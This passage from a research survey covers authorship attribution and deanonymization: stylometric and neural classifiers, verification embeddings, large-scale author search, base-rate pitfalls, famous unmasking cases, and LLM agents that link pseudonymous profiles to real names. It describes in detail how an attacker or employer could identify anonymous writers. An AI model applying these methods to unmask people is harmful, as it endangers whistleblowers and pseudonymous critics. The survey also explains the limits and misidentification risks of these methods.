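| CMCC, new topic | 82.54 | 52.38 | 49.21 |
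| CMCC, new genre | 84.13 | 57.14 | 45.24 |
| Guardian, random split | 100 | 86.28 | 84.23 |
| Guardian, new topic | 86.92 | 69.23 | 75.64 |
| Guardian, new genre | 87.22 | 72.08 | 75.56 |

In the CMCC collection, the n-gram system led BERT by 26 points on familiar topics and by 33 on new ones, so the change of topic explains only about a fifth of the larger gap. On the Guardian articles, a new topic lowered the n-gram system's score by 13 points and BERT's by 9. These results give little support to the idea that BERT learns topics and n-grams learn style.

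Most of the CMCC gap probably comes from the small amount of training text. Each of the 21 students wrote 36 short pieces, some of which Tyo and colleagues had to hold back for testing. Fine-tuning adjusts 110 million parameters, so the network can fit a few hundred texts in many ways, most of which will not carry over to new texts. A linear classifier with a few thousand counts can fit them in fewer ways. Removing rare features can also help. In a 2018 study that Wang cites, Markov and colleagues raised a classifier's accuracy on new Guardian topics from 64.3% to 73.2% by discarding every trigram that occurred fewer than 200 times, which left only 341 features.

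The rest of the gap may come from how BERT represents words. Like GloVe, it gives similar numbers to words that occur in the same contexts. Altakrori and colleagues point out that "color" and "colour" should therefore have almost the same representation, although the difference between them helps to identify a writer. They also used a version of BERT that converts all text to lower case, which removes any evidence of how a writer capitalizes.

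All the collections with new topics or genres are small. Tyo and colleagues expect BERT to overtake n-grams on new topics too when there is more text per author, but they did not test this.

### The topic confusion test

An ordinary cross-topic test measures how often a classifier fails on new topics, but not whether it fails because it relied on subject matter or because it learned too little about style. Altakrori and colleagues designed the topic confusion test to separate these two causes.

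Suppose Employees 17 and 23 write only about invoices in the training emails, and Employees 31 and 35 write only about hiring. In the test emails, the two pairs swap subjects. A classifier that has learned to connect the word "interview" with Employees 31 and 35 will attribute Employee 17's email about hiring to one of them. If it confuses Employee 17 with Employee 23 instead, the topic can't explain the error, because those two wrote about the same subjects in both sets. Their styles may be too similar for the classifier to tell apart.

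Altakrori and colleagues ran this test on 12 Guardian columnists, split into two groups of six, and repeated it with 100 random arrangements of columnists and topics. They used about ten training articles, or some 10,500 words, per columnist. They tuned the classifiers on articles about the remaining topics.

When a classifier is wrong, it picks one of the five other people in the true author's group or one of the six in the other group. If its mistakes were unrelated to subject, about 55% of them (6 in 11) would fall in the other group. The last column below gives the actual share, calculated from the published error rates. The other figures are percentages of all test articles.

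| Method | Correct | Wrong, own group | Wrong, other group | Share of mistakes in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style statistics | 63.1 | 15.7 | 21.2 | 57% |
| Part-of-speech n-grams | 72.0 | 11.5 | 16.6 | 59% |
| Character n-grams | 70.1 | 6.8 | 23.2 | 77% |
| Word n-grams | 62.5 | 7.9 | 29.6 | 79% |
| BERT with fixed parameters | 33.1 | 19.9 | 47.0 | 70% |
| BERT, one model per author | 52.1 | 8.4 | 39.6 | 83% |

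The style statistics and the word n-grams were almost equally accurate, but they made different kinds of mistakes. The style statistics' mistakes were nearly unrelated to subject, so their weakness was capturing too little about each writer. The word n-grams rarely confused two people in the same group, and most of their mistakes came from the swap.

BERT with one model per author relied on topic more than the other methods did. It attributed 39.6% of the articles to somebody in the other group, more than twice the rate for part-of-speech n-grams. On the ordinary cross-topic test, the two methods had scored about the same, at 71.1% and 71.0%. But the researchers had raised BERT's score by using the whole set of unlabeled test articles to adjust the scores of the different author models. Without this, its accuracy was 67.3%. An attacker with a single anonymous text could not make the same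 adjustment.

BERT classifiers of the most common design may depend less on subject than these results suggest. In that design, which Altakrori and colleagues did not test, fine-tuning changes all of BERT's parameters and a single output layer chooses among the authors. On new Guardian topics, their BERT with fixed parameters was right 37.5% of the time, while the fine-tuned BERT in VALLA had a macro-accuracy of 75.64%. The two teams used different versions of the collection and different splits, but fixing the parameters must account for much of the difference.

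A neural network can learn style when its training texts don't let it rely on subject matter instead. Wang describes a 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues with parallel Bible translations, which have the same content but different wording. They trained a classifier based on RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, to distinguish the styles. When they arranged the training passages so that content alone gave away the right label, the classifier scored 94.9% on similar passages but 55.3% on passages without that link, where guessing would give 50%. When the training passages had no such link, it scored 87.4% and 86.7% on the same two tests. Only the training data differed between the two cases. In a company's mail archive, subject and sender nearly always go together, so a classifier trained on it could easily learn to identify senders by subject instead of style.

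### Masking the content words

The simplest way to remove the shortcut is to hide the words that carry the subject. Altakrori and colleagues used a method by Stamatatos that keeps the most frequent words in a general collection of English and replaces each letter of the others with an asterisk and each digit with a number sign. In their tests the best cutoff was around the 1,600 or 1,700 most frequent words. The sentence "Please resend invoice 4417 before the audit" would become something like this:

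`Please ****** ******* #### before the *****`

The program then counts n-grams as usual. It can still use word lengths, punctuation, and the common words around each gap.

In the topic confusion test with word n-grams, masking cut the share of articles attributed to an author in the other group from 29.6% to 15.3%. The share attributed to the wrong author in the right group stayed at 7.9%, so masking had removed information about subject without losing much about style. Adding style statistics and part-of-speech n-grams to the masked text gave 83.3% accuracy, the best result in the test.

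Masking can also reduce accuracy. According to Wang, Stamatatos found in 2017 that masking raised accuracy from 66.2% to 75.1% on Guardian articles about new topics, but lowered it from 80.6% to 78.2% on news stories whose topics were the same in training and testing. An attacker therefore has to judge how much the anonymous text differs in topic from the samples before deciding whether to mask.

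Accuracy also depends on which words the program hides. Sundararajan and Woodard (2018, again in Wang's account) tested a character-based compression model on Guardian articles about new topics. Hiding only proper nouns, such as the names of people and places, raised accuracy from 70.4% to 80.3%. Hiding all common nouns lowered it slightly, from 70.4% to 69.1%, and lowered it by 14 points on film reviews. Names mostly reflect the subject, but a writer's choice of common nouns evidently also helps identify the writer.

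The evidence for masking content words is weaker with neural networks. Zhu and Jurgens (2021) trained a network based on RoBERTa to decide whether two sets of Amazon reviews had the same author. Wang reports an F1 of 0.831 on the full text, 0.786 with the content words masked, and 0.795 with only the content words. The network did nearly as well with either kind of word alone as with both. It had learned some style, and content words can also reflect style, since one reviewer may write "purchase" where another writes "buy".

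A test labeled "cross-topic" may still contain clues about topic. In a 2024 study that Wang cites, Sawatphol and colleagues took a verification benchmark with that label and tested a model that used only content words. Its AUC was 0.95 even on samples they had selected to control for topic. Some of that score may reflect writers' personal word choice, but a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a method has learned style.

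### One GPT-2 model per author

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small language model on the books of each of eight novelists: Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. The models used OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 design but started from random parameters, so each learned only from one author's books. A fine-tuned BERT, by contrast, has already been trained on general English text.

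For each author, the researchers held back one book and trained a model on 643,041 tokens from that author's other books. They stopped training when the average cross-entropy loss fell to 3.0, meaning the model gave the actual next token a probability of about 5% on average. They then computed each model's loss on the held-back books and attributed each book to the author whose model had the lowest loss. The perplexity method uses the same principle, since perplexity is the exponential of this loss. They repeated the whole procedure ten times, with a different random choice of books and passages each time.

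Every attribution was correct. The models usually learned to distinguish their own author within one or two passes through the training text, although Twain's took 77. Stropkay and colleagues also applied the method to the fifteenth Oz book, which the publisher credited to Baum but scholars now attribute to Thompson. The model trained on Thompson's Oz books predicted it better than the model trained on Baum's. To check whether subject matter explained the results, they tested both models on a book by each author set outside Oz, and the correct author's model had the lower loss both times.

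The researchers trained new models on altered texts to find out what the original models had learned. In one version they replaced every content word with the same marker and kept the function words, in another they replaced every function word and kept the content words, and in a third they replaced each word with its part of speech. They counted an author as recognizable if the model predicted that author's held-back books better than other people's by a margin that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials.

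| Training text | Recognizable authors |
|---|---|
| Everything | 8 of 8 |
| Content words only | 6 of 8 |
| Function words only | 5 of 8 |
| Parts of speech only | 3 of 8 |

The difference between content words and function words was not statistically significant, but both versions were clearly worse than the full text. Results varied widely by author. Austen's content words easily set her apart from the other seven, but her function words did not set her apart at all. Thompson was recognizable by her function words but much less so by her content words, and one reason may be that she shared the Oz setting with Baum.

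A model trained on function words alone also has more information than Delta or the Federalist method, which use only counts. Markers take the place of the content words, so the model can learn the order and spacing of the function words. It is therefore surprising that the model's results for three of the eight authors still fell short.

The perfect score is hard to generalize to ordinary people. The study had about 20 times as much training text per novelist as the company has per employee, and the texts to be identified were whole books. There were only eight candidates, several from different periods. Stropkay and colleagues did not test the method on short texts or compare it with n-grams on the same books.

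### Function words alone against a neural network

A well-controlled test would train a function word classifier and a fine-tuned BERT on the same texts by the same candidate authors, then test both on texts about a different subject. No published comparison meets all of these conditions.

Altakrori and colleagues tested a set of style statistics, three quarters of which are function words. On the ordinary cross-topic test, these statistics were right 61.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for BERT with fixed parameters and 67.3% for BERT with one model per author. On the topic confusion test, the statistics beat both, with 63.1% against 33.1% and 52.1%. Whether they beat BERT with one model per author therefore depends on how strongly the test penalizes a classifier for relying on topic.

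Wang's survey reports a similar reversal in results from the same researcher's 2025 doctoral thesis. A linear classifier used features modeled on the work of the stylometry researcher Moshe Koppel, who has often relied on function words, though Wang does not specify whether the classifier used other features. On texts by 45 authors about familiar topics, the linear classifier was right 64% of the time and a fine-tuned RoBERTa 87%. On another collection, with new topics, the linear classifier was right 29% of the time and RoBERTa 19%. The two collections have different authors, so RoBERTa's fall from 87% to 19% cannot be attributed to topic alone, but both classifiers were tested on both collections.

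Other comparisons are less informative. In Avram's comparison on Romanian stories, BERT and the classifiers that used counts of prepositions, adverbs and conjunctions were trained on different amounts of text. Wang and Riddell (2022) tested RoBERTa and a support vector machine that used function characters on Chinese news stories with controlled topics, and both models did worse than the researchers expected. CNNs have mostly been compared with character n-gram systems, which the better CNNs beat on short, plentiful texts such as tweets.

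The evidence so far favors a neural classifier over function words alone when the anonymous text resembles the samples and each candidate has written a lot. Function words may do better on an unfamiliar subject, but in the survey's example they still give the wrong author most of the time. Full n-gram systems compete much better with neural classifiers. They usually beat function words, so an attacker has little reason to use function words alone. In VALLA, they also beat BERT on all four collections with about 50,000 words per author or fewer.

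### Writers who keep to one subject

A classifier that relies on subject matter may still expose a writer, although researchers usually treat that reliance as a defect. Suppose a tax accountant publishes signed articles about tax law and also runs a pseudonymous account that only discusses tax law. A classifier that has only learned to recognize the topic will still connect the two, provided that few other candidates write about it. Cross-topic tests will understate the danger to this person because both sets of writing are on the same topic, so the higher scores from same-topic tests are the better guide.

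Changing one's style might not help such a writer either. In a 2026 study that Wang summarizes, Malik and Awan had a language model rewrite texts heavily and then tried to attribute them with a neural network. Accuracy fell by 66.5 points on blog posts. It rose by one point, within chance variation, on Reuters stories from the CCAT50 collection, where each journalist covers a fixed subject. The researchers' explanation is that the subject still identified the author.

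Subject matter cannot separate candidates who write about the same subject. If the accountant works in a department of 30 people who all write about tax, the attacker has to rely on style. If five of the company's 40 employees deal with invoices, a mention of invoices in the complaint can at best narrow the list to those five, and is no evidence of which one wrote it.

A classifier that relies on subject matter will have trouble recognizing a specialist who writes anonymously about something new, such as an accountant complaining about a bullying manager. It may attribute the complaint to someone who writes about managers in ordinary email, such as the personnel officer. That mistake would give the accountant some protection but put the blame on a colleague. The topic confusion test measured this kind of mistake, and BERT with one model per author made it with two articles in five.

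People who write about many subjects get less of this protection. In a 2014 study that Wang describes, Sapkota and colleagues trained classifiers on the student texts and tested them on a new topic. Training on several topics beat training on one in all 24 comparisons, even when both used only four texts per student. A classifier trained on varied subjects can find the habits that stay the same across them. An archive of emails about budgets, holidays and printer problems is therefore more useful for identifying who wrote the complaint than the same number of emails about invoices.

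Before accusing anyone, an employer could check whether the program relies on subject matter. It could train the program on each employee's emails about some subjects and test it on that employee's emails about others, or mask the content words and see whether the same name still comes first. If the name changes, the original match probably came from what the complaint was about. If it stays the same, subject matter is a less likely explanation, but the attribution is still only as reliable as the method is on a single 500-word text.

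## Searching among thousands of possible authors

The classifiers described so far choose from a fixed list of authors. That suits an employer with 40 suspects, but someone trying to unmask a pseudonymous Reddit user may have no list. To cover 100,000 bloggers, a classifier like BertAA would need labeled training texts from each of them and about 77 million weights in its output layer alone. It could identify only the bloggers it was trained on, and its developers would have to retrain it to add another. Training can also break down on long lists, as it did for Matsubara and colleagues in some runs with 600 customers.

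An attacker can train a network to judge whether two texts have the same author, using texts by people who have nothing to do with the case. The attacker then uses the network to compare the unsigned text with every text in a large collection and ranks the authors by similarity.

### From two texts to two embeddings

A Siamese network processes two texts separately with the same weights and then compares the results. A typical Siamese BERT represents each token as a list of 768 numbers and averages these lists to get one embedding for the whole text. The distance between two embeddings measures how different the texts are.

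Without further training, that distance depends mainly on subject matter, so two complaints about managers lie close together whoever wrote them. Training changes this with a contrastive loss. For two texts at distance *d*, the usual form is

$$L = y\,d^2 + (1-y)\,\max(0,\; m-d)^2$$

Here *y* is 1 if the texts have the same author and 0 if they don't, and *m* is a margin that the developers choose. If *m* is 1, two emails by Employee 17 at distance 0.8 give a loss of 0.64, and training pulls them together. An email by Employee 17 and one by Employee 23 at distance 0.3 give a loss of 0.49, and training pushes them apart. If their distance were 1.2, the loss would be zero and training would not move them.

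BERT can also process both texts at once, so that attention connects words in one with words in the other. In *Transferring BERT-like Transformers' Knowledge for Authorship Verification*, Manolache, Brad and colleagues (2021) compared this joint design with the Siamese one on pairs of fan fiction stories. When the authors in the test also appeared in the training data, the joint version had an AUC of 0.986 and the Siamese version 0.931. When nearly all the authors were new, the scores were 0.953 and 0.927. The joint version is more accurate but much slower to search with. To compare one unsigned text with 100,000 others, it has to run 100,000 times. A Siamese network runs once on the unsigned text, because the program can compute and store the other embeddings in advance.

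Manolache and colleagues also checked which words influenced the decisions and found that the networks relied heavily on character names and the fictional world. They had expected the networks to learn habits of style.

### Verification in VALLA

Tyo and colleagues also tested verification in VALLA. Their verifier subtracts one text's n-gram counts from the other's and passes the differences to a linear classifier. The table shows AUC.

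| Collection | N-grams | Compression | Siamese BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 0.541 | 0.623 | 0.920 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.774 | 0.649 | 0.894 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.962 |
| Fan fiction | 0.972 | 0.792 | 0.971 |

On the blogs, BERT's AUC was 0.92, while the n-gram verifier was barely better than guessing. Short posts can't fully explain the n-gram result, since the Amazon reviews are even shorter. Tyo and colleagues explain BERT's success by the small number of labels in verification. There are only two, "same author" and "different authors", so even a modest collection provides many examples of each, whereas an attribution classifier has to learn each author from that author's texts alone.

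BERT and the n-grams tied on fan fiction, the only one of the four tests in which none of the test authors appear in the training data. In the other three, BERT may have learned something about the people it was tested on, an advantage an attacker would not have when searching among authors the model was not trained on.

### Hard negatives

To use a verifier for attribution, Tyo and colleagues averaged the embeddings of ten texts by each author into a profile and picked the author whose profile was closest to the unsigned text. This method's macro-accuracy averaged 59.9% across five collections, compared with 76.8% for the ordinary BERT classifier.

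Attribution requires a much harder comparison because the right author must rank above every other candidate. At an AUC of 0.92, a pair of texts by different authors looks more alike than a pair by the same author 8% of the time. With 49 wrong bloggers, an average of about four would therefore rank ahead of the right one. The real results were better than this, probably because a profile built from ten texts is more reliable than a single post and because the mistakes are concentrated in a few difficult texts.

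Training on random pairs does little to fix this. Most texts by different authors are already far apart and contribute nothing to the loss. Hard-negative mining looks through each batch of training texts for the ones by other authors that lie closest, and trains on those. Tyo and colleagues combined it with a triplet loss, which compares a text *a* with a text *p* by the same author and a text *n* by someone else:

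$$L = \max(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m)$$

Suppose *a* and *p* are two emails by Employee 17 at distance 0.6, and the margin is 0.2. A message by someone else at distance 1.5 from *a* gives a loss of zero. One at distance 0.5, closer to *a* than *p* is, gives a loss of 0.3, and training adjusts the network to tell the two writers apart.

On the 50-author blog collection, macro-accuracy rose from 67.21% to 72.42% with hard negatives, close to the ordinary classifier's 74.95%. The AUC rose only from 0.923 to 0.928, so a good verification score is a poor guide to how well a network can pick one person out of many. Hard negatives may not explain the whole gain, because the network trained without them used the contrastive loss instead of the triplet loss.

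### Learned author representations

An authorship representation is a network that turns any writer's texts into an embedding that can be compared with those of other writers. The best-known attempt to build one that works across all kinds of writing is *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021). Its network takes up to 16 short excerpts by one person, processes each with a version of BERT, and combines the results into a single list of 512 numbers. Combining several posts suits pseudonymous accounts, whose individual comments may be only a sentence long.

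Their loss compares each collection of texts with many others at once:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{s_c/\tau}}$$

Here *s*⁺ is the similarity to a collection by the same author, the sum runs over that collection and all those by other people in the batch, and τ is a constant called the temperature. This is the softmax and cross-entropy of an ordinary classifier, except that the labels are the other texts in the batch and change with each batch. Suppose τ is 0.1, the right match has a similarity of 0.8, and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.3. The right match then gets a probability of 88%. The wrong one at 0.6 counts about 20 times as much in the sum as the one at 0.3, so the loss automatically concentrates on hard negatives.

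Rivera Soto and colleagues trained one network on text by a million Reddit users, one on text by 100,000 Amazon reviewers, and one on text by fan fiction writers. They tested each on new authors from all three sites. The table shows how often the true author was among the first eight results. Among the 16,456 fan fiction authors, random guessing would succeed about 0.05% of the time.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Amazon | Tested on fan fiction |
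|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 65.6% | 68.9% | 41.6% |
| Amazon | 23.7% | 82.5% | 36.4% |
| Fan fiction | 12.1% | 28.9% | 50.9% |

The Reddit network did surprisingly well on the other two sites, scoring more than 80% as high as a network trained on the site itself. The Amazon and fan fiction networks transferred badly. Rivera Soto and colleagues think that Reddit users write about more varied subjects, so the network can rely less on topic to identify them. The amount of data also mattered. When the Reddit network was trained on only 100,000 users, its score on fan fiction fell from 41.6% to 36.7%, about the same as the Amazon network's. They concluded that neural authorship models are in general not universal.

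In every test, the two sets of texts came from the same site, so these results don't show that the network can connect a person's Reddit account to their Amazon reviews. Someone trying to unmask a pseudonymous writer usually has to match different kinds of text.

#### Matching across genres

HIATUS, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tests this harder case. According to Wang, each recruit wrote in five genres, including instructions, board game reviews and news reports, and the matching text is always in a different genre from the unsigned one. In one example, the unsigned text explains how to make a curtain tie-back, and the matching text is a news report about earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. The wrong answers include instructions for making a rug and an article on war reporting, both written by other people.

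*Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses both designs that Manolache and colleagues compared, with larger language models in place of BERT. A fast network with stored embeddings searches the whole pool of tens of thousands of authors. A slower network then processes the unsigned text together with each of the best matches and reranks those matches. The training data contained two texts from each of 197,559 authors, with each pair chosen to differ in subject as much as possible.

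Agarwal and colleagues found that the slower network needed three kinds of negative examples: texts that resemble the unsigned one, texts that resemble the correct match, and random texts. When trained with only the first kind, as is standard for search engines, it did not learn enough about style. In the curtain example, it would have been trained to reject the rug instructions but not the other news article. The complete system ranked a correct match in the top eight more often than the previous best system did, by 22.3 percentage points on long texts and 34.4 points on medium-length ones.

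#### How far the newest networks have come

Later researchers changed how the networks compare texts. In a 2026 experiment that Wang describes, Kulumba and colleagues trained two networks from the same starting model with the same data and loss function. One averaged each text into a single list of numbers, while the other kept separate numbers for each part of a text and compared texts part by part. The averaging network found the author in its top 20 results 12.1% of the time, while the other did so 49.7% of the time. Averaging evidently discards much of the information about a writer.

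*AuthBench* (2026) is the broadest test so far, with 428,150 texts by 153,825 people in ten languages. About half of the texts are between 11 and 100 tokens long. The researchers compared 47 neural models without training them on this collection. In searches among 21,808 texts, the best model placed a text by the right author in its top five 25.8% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the best method based on character sequences. Results ranged from 19% for Russian to 42.5% for Chinese. A version of Meta's Llama model was the best at verification, or judging whether two texts have the same author. It reached an AUC of 0.968 but succeeded in only 24.7% of searches. Even with that AUC, an average of about 700 wrong texts would rank ahead of the right one in a search among 21,808. Many of the comparisons are between texts in different languages, which probably inflates the verification score.

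Topic remains a problem for these networks as well. In a 2022 study that Wang reports, Wegmann and colleagues tested a Reddit verifier on pairs of comments. Its AUC was 0.79 when the comments by different authors came from anywhere on the site, but 0.58 when they came from the same conversation and so shared a topic. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) warns that completely separating style from topic may be impossible.

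### A hundred thousand blogs

Programs that count features were searching large collections years before these networks existed. *Authorship attribution with thousands of candidate authors* (2006) used ordinary search-engine methods to identify bloggers and added a rule for when to guess. Privacy researchers began to take notice with *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012), which used 100,000 authors, when earlier work on style had rarely gone beyond a few hundred.

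Arvind Narayanan and his colleagues removed three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and tested whether a program could tell which of 100,000 blogs they came from. They converted each post into about 1,200 numbers, such as the frequency of function words and of words in capital letters, and measures of sentence structure. Narayanan wrote in *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) that the team filtered out signatures and avoided features related to subject matter.

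The program's first choice was right 20% of the time, and the true author was among its top 20 choices 35% of the time. The average blog had about 20 posts for comparison. For bloggers with 40 to 50 posts, accuracy rose to 30–35%.

The program was far more dangerous when it could decline to guess. Its precision then rose from 20% to over 80%, while its recall halved to 10%. Among 100,000 anonymous bloggers, it would correctly name about 10,000 and misidentify about 2,500. It would probably fail to name a particular blogger, but it could be very useful to someone who wants to expose as many people as possible and doesn't care which.

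Narayanan and colleagues also tried the harder problem of matching two different blogs by one person. They searched 3.5 million Google profiles for people who listed more than one blog and found about 2,000 pairs. The program picked the right blog out of 99,999 others about 12% of the time. When it could abstain, precision rose to just over 50% and recall again fell by half, so nearly half the names it gave would still be wrong. In both experiments the right blog was always in the collection. For an anonymous writer with no public blog, any name the program gave would be wrong.

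### Why a good verifier accuses the wrong people

Suppose a verifier recognizes 95% of true matches and wrongly accepts only 1% of other people. That is much better than the best verifier in *AuthBench*, whose two error rates are both 7.6% when its threshold is set to make them equal. If an attacker compares an unsigned text with writing by 10,000 people, one of whom wrote it, the hypothetical verifier will probably accept the author, but it will also accept about 100 of the others. Across many such searches, only about one match in 106 would be right.

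For *N* people including the author, with a share *s* of true matches recognized and a share *f* of others wrongly accepted, the share of matches that are right is

$$\frac{s}{s + (N-1)f}$$

| People on the list | Wrong matches on average | Matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 83% |
| 40 | 0.39 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.9% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row, but the initial odds differ, and they matter here as they did for the Federalist Papers. The verifier is 95 times as likely to report a match for the true author as for another person (0.95 / 0.01). Among 20 suspects, the initial odds are 19 to 1 against any one of them, and a match changes them to 5 to 1 in favor. Among 10,000 people, the initial odds are 9,999 to 1 against, and after a match they are still about 105 to 1 against.

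To be right 83% of the time among 10,000 people, the verifier would have to wrongly accept no more than about one person in 53,000. Developers would need hundreds of thousands of test comparisons to measure an error rate that low.

All these figures apply only if the author is on the list. If there is only a 50% chance that one of the company's 40 employees wrote the complaint, the share of correct matches falls from 71% to about 55%.

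An attacker can rank the 101 matches by score, which should put the author near the top more often than chance would. Several texts from the same account give more evidence than one, but someone who happens to write like the author in one post will probably do so in the next. A second text therefore helps less than it would if the results were independent. With independent results, a person who matched both texts in a pool of 10,000 candidates would have a nearly even chance of being the author. It is more effective to shorten the list of candidates before comparing styles, for example by keeping only people who live in the right city.

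### Identifications outside the laboratory

In the best-known real cases, investigators already had a short list of possible authors, and sometimes a single name, before anyone compared writing styles. The analysts read the texts carefully or counted features rather than using neural networks like those described above.

In 1995 *The Washington Post* published a 35,000-word manifesto by the Unabomber, who had been mailing bombs for 17 years. David Kaczynski and his wife noticed that its ideas and phrases resembled his brother Ted's, and they gave the FBI letters and essays Ted had written. The agent James Fitzgerald compared these with the manifesto by hand. He had only one suspect to consider, whom David had already identified. The FBI used the similarities to obtain a search warrant for Ted's cabin, and the judge upheld the warrant after Ted's lawyers disputed the comparison in court. The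 search found a live bomb and a draft of the manifesto, which were far stronger evidence than the similarities in style.

In 2013 a Twitter user told a *Sunday Times* journalist that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel by an unknown author called Robert Galbraith. The newspaper noticed that Galbraith and Rowling shared an agent and a publisher, and asked Patrick Juola, a computer scientist at Duquesne University, for help. He compared the book with one novel by Rowling and one each by the British crime writers Ruth Rendell, P. D. James and Val McDermid. He measured word lengths, the 100 most common words, pairs of adjacent words, and sequences of four characters.

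Rowling was the closest or second-closest match on all four measures, and no other writer was. If the results were random, a given author would do this one time in 16. Juola treated the result as support for the tip, not as proof. Rowling then admitted that she was Galbraith. How much credit the software deserves is debatable, because the tip came from a friend of the wife of a lawyer whose firm worked for Rowling. With evidence this weak, Juola's program could not have found her among all British novelists.

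The identity of Elena Ferrante, the pseudonymous Italian novelist, remains unresolved. In 2016 the journalist Claudio Gatti used financial records to argue that she was Anita Raja, a translator. In a study published in 2018, Arjuna Tuzzi and Michele Cortelazzo compared Ferrante's novels with those of 39 other Italian authors, using word frequencies and related measures. The closest match was Domenico Starnone, Raja's husband, who has denied writing the books. Raja was not among the 39 because she had published no novels of her own, so the study can't settle whether she, Starnone or the two together wrote Ferrante's novels.

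The most contested case is Q, the anonymous poster whose messages started the QAnon conspiracy movement in 2017. In February 2022 *The New York Times* reported on two separate studies. OrphAnalytics, a Swiss company, compared the frequencies of three-character sequences. The French researchers Florian Cafiero and Jean-Baptiste Camps trained a classifier on known writings by 13 suspects suggested by journalists' investigations, then applied it to successive stretches of Q's posts. Both teams concluded that Paul Furber, a South African software developer, probably wrote the early messages and that Ron Watkins, who helped run the website 8chan, took over in 2018.

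The French team reported that its program recognized the two men's known writing 98% and 99% of the time. Those rates come from texts whose author was on the list, so they don't give the chance that Q was one of the 13. Q's clipped, cryptic messages are also unlike most of the writing used for comparison. Both men denied being Q. Furber did not deny the resemblance, but said that Q had influenced how he and other followers wrote. If so, his writing could resemble Q's because he picked up Q's style, and comparing his later writing with Q's posts can't rule that out. Text that Furber wrote before Q's first message in October 2017 would be better evidence, because he could not yet have been imitating Q.

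## How personal details in published text expose the writer

Published text exposes its writer in two ways. Text under a person's own name gives an attacker labeled samples of that person's style. Personal details in an unsigned text narrow down who could have written it, and a classifier that can't identify the writer among thousands of candidates can succeed when there are only ten.

People often attach their names to more text than they realize. For a February 2026 study, Lermen and colleagues found 995 accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public biographies linked to the owner's LinkedIn profile. Such a link connects a name to every comment the account has posted. An attacker can train a classifier on those comments, or store their embeddings and compare them with unsigned text found later. Signed reviews and old blogs can be used in the same way,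 and deleting them doesn't remove the copies that other people have saved.

### From half a million people to ten

Suppose somebody complains about a hospital under a pseudonym. Over a few months, her posts reveal that she lives in a city with 500,000 adults, works as a nurse, is in her late thirties and has twins, though none of these facts identifies her on its own.

| What the posts reveal | Share of adults | People who fit so far |
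|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | – | 500,000 |
| Is a nurse | 1% | 5,000 |
| Is in her late thirties | 10% | 500 |
| Has twins | 2% | 10 |

Multiplying the shares is correct only if the traits are independent, and these aren't. Many adults are retired but few nurses are, so an age band that contains 10% of adults might contain 15% of nurses. If 4% of the nurses in that band have twins, 30 people are left instead of 10. Some facts add nothing, as when the attacker already knows that she is a nurse and then learns that she works in health care.

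Once personal details have narrowed the candidates to ten, writing style can identify the writer much more reliably. The verifier that recognizes 95% of true matches and wrongly accepts 1% of other people would accept about 5,000 wrong adults in the whole city, but among ten candidates 91% of its matches would be right. The attacker still has to find out who the ten are, perhaps from staff lists and social media, and collect some writing by each of them.

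The list may also be wrong, because people change details to protect themselves and attackers misread jokes. If each of the three facts about the nurse independently has a 10% chance of being false, there is about a 27% chance that she is missing from the list. If she is missing, a closed-set classifier would name the wrong person.

An employer starts with a much shorter list of possible writers and knows more about each of them. If the 500-word complaint mentions eleven years at the company, and personnel files show that only six of the 40 employees have worked there that long, the employer can rule out the other 34. If it describes a meeting, the managers may remember who was there.

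### Structured records and free text

Long before researchers could automate the search, they knew that a few ordinary facts can identify a person. Around 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated that the combination of zip code, birth date and gender is unique for 87% of the US population. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Eighty years of birth dates and two genders make about 58,000 combinations. If a zip code's 10,000 residents are spread over them at random, about 84% share theirs with nobody.

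Tastes can identify people as well. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan, who later led the study of 100,000 blogs, and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of films per person. Both results depended on structured data, in which every fact has its own column, whereas somebody had to read forum posts to find the facts in them. Lermen and colleagues argue that this work protected most pseudonymous accounts, since investigators would do it only for important targets.

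Text also reveals facts that the writer never states. Sousa and Kern distinguish private information that a text states openly, such as a location, from information that a reader can infer, such as political views. Deleting a place name may not help if the remaining description fits only one place.

In 2024 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer attributes such as location, occupation and income from Reddit posts. According to Wen and Li's summary in *AgentDoxx* (2026), the models combined clues from many separate remarks. For example, a complaint about night trams, a photo of a river and a question about a local tax could together suggest a city. A patient investigator could have noticed the same clues, so the models mainly reduced the effort required. In 2025 Du and colleagues built a profiling system that extracted attributes from pseudonymous accounts with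 85–92% accuracy, but the researchers still searched LinkedIn by hand to connect those attributes to real people.

### From a profile to a name

Lermen and colleagues automated that last step. They first used an agent, a language model that can search the web and choose its own next search. To test it on pseudonymous accounts whose owners they already knew, they took accounts that people had openly connected to their real identities and removed the connection. A language model summarized each person's posts, deleting names, web addresses and usernames but keeping employers, schools, hobbies and the names of colleagues. The agent then had to find the person.

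| Test profiles | People | Correctly named | Wrongly named | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users with a LinkedIn link | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25 | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 (52%) | 5 | 72% |
| Software engineers asking for career advice on Reddit | 36 | 9 (25%) | 1 | 90% |

For nearly everyone else, the agent gave no name. Each search cost between $1 and $4. The engineers were probably harder to find because many discussed their profession in general terms, without mentioning employers or projects.

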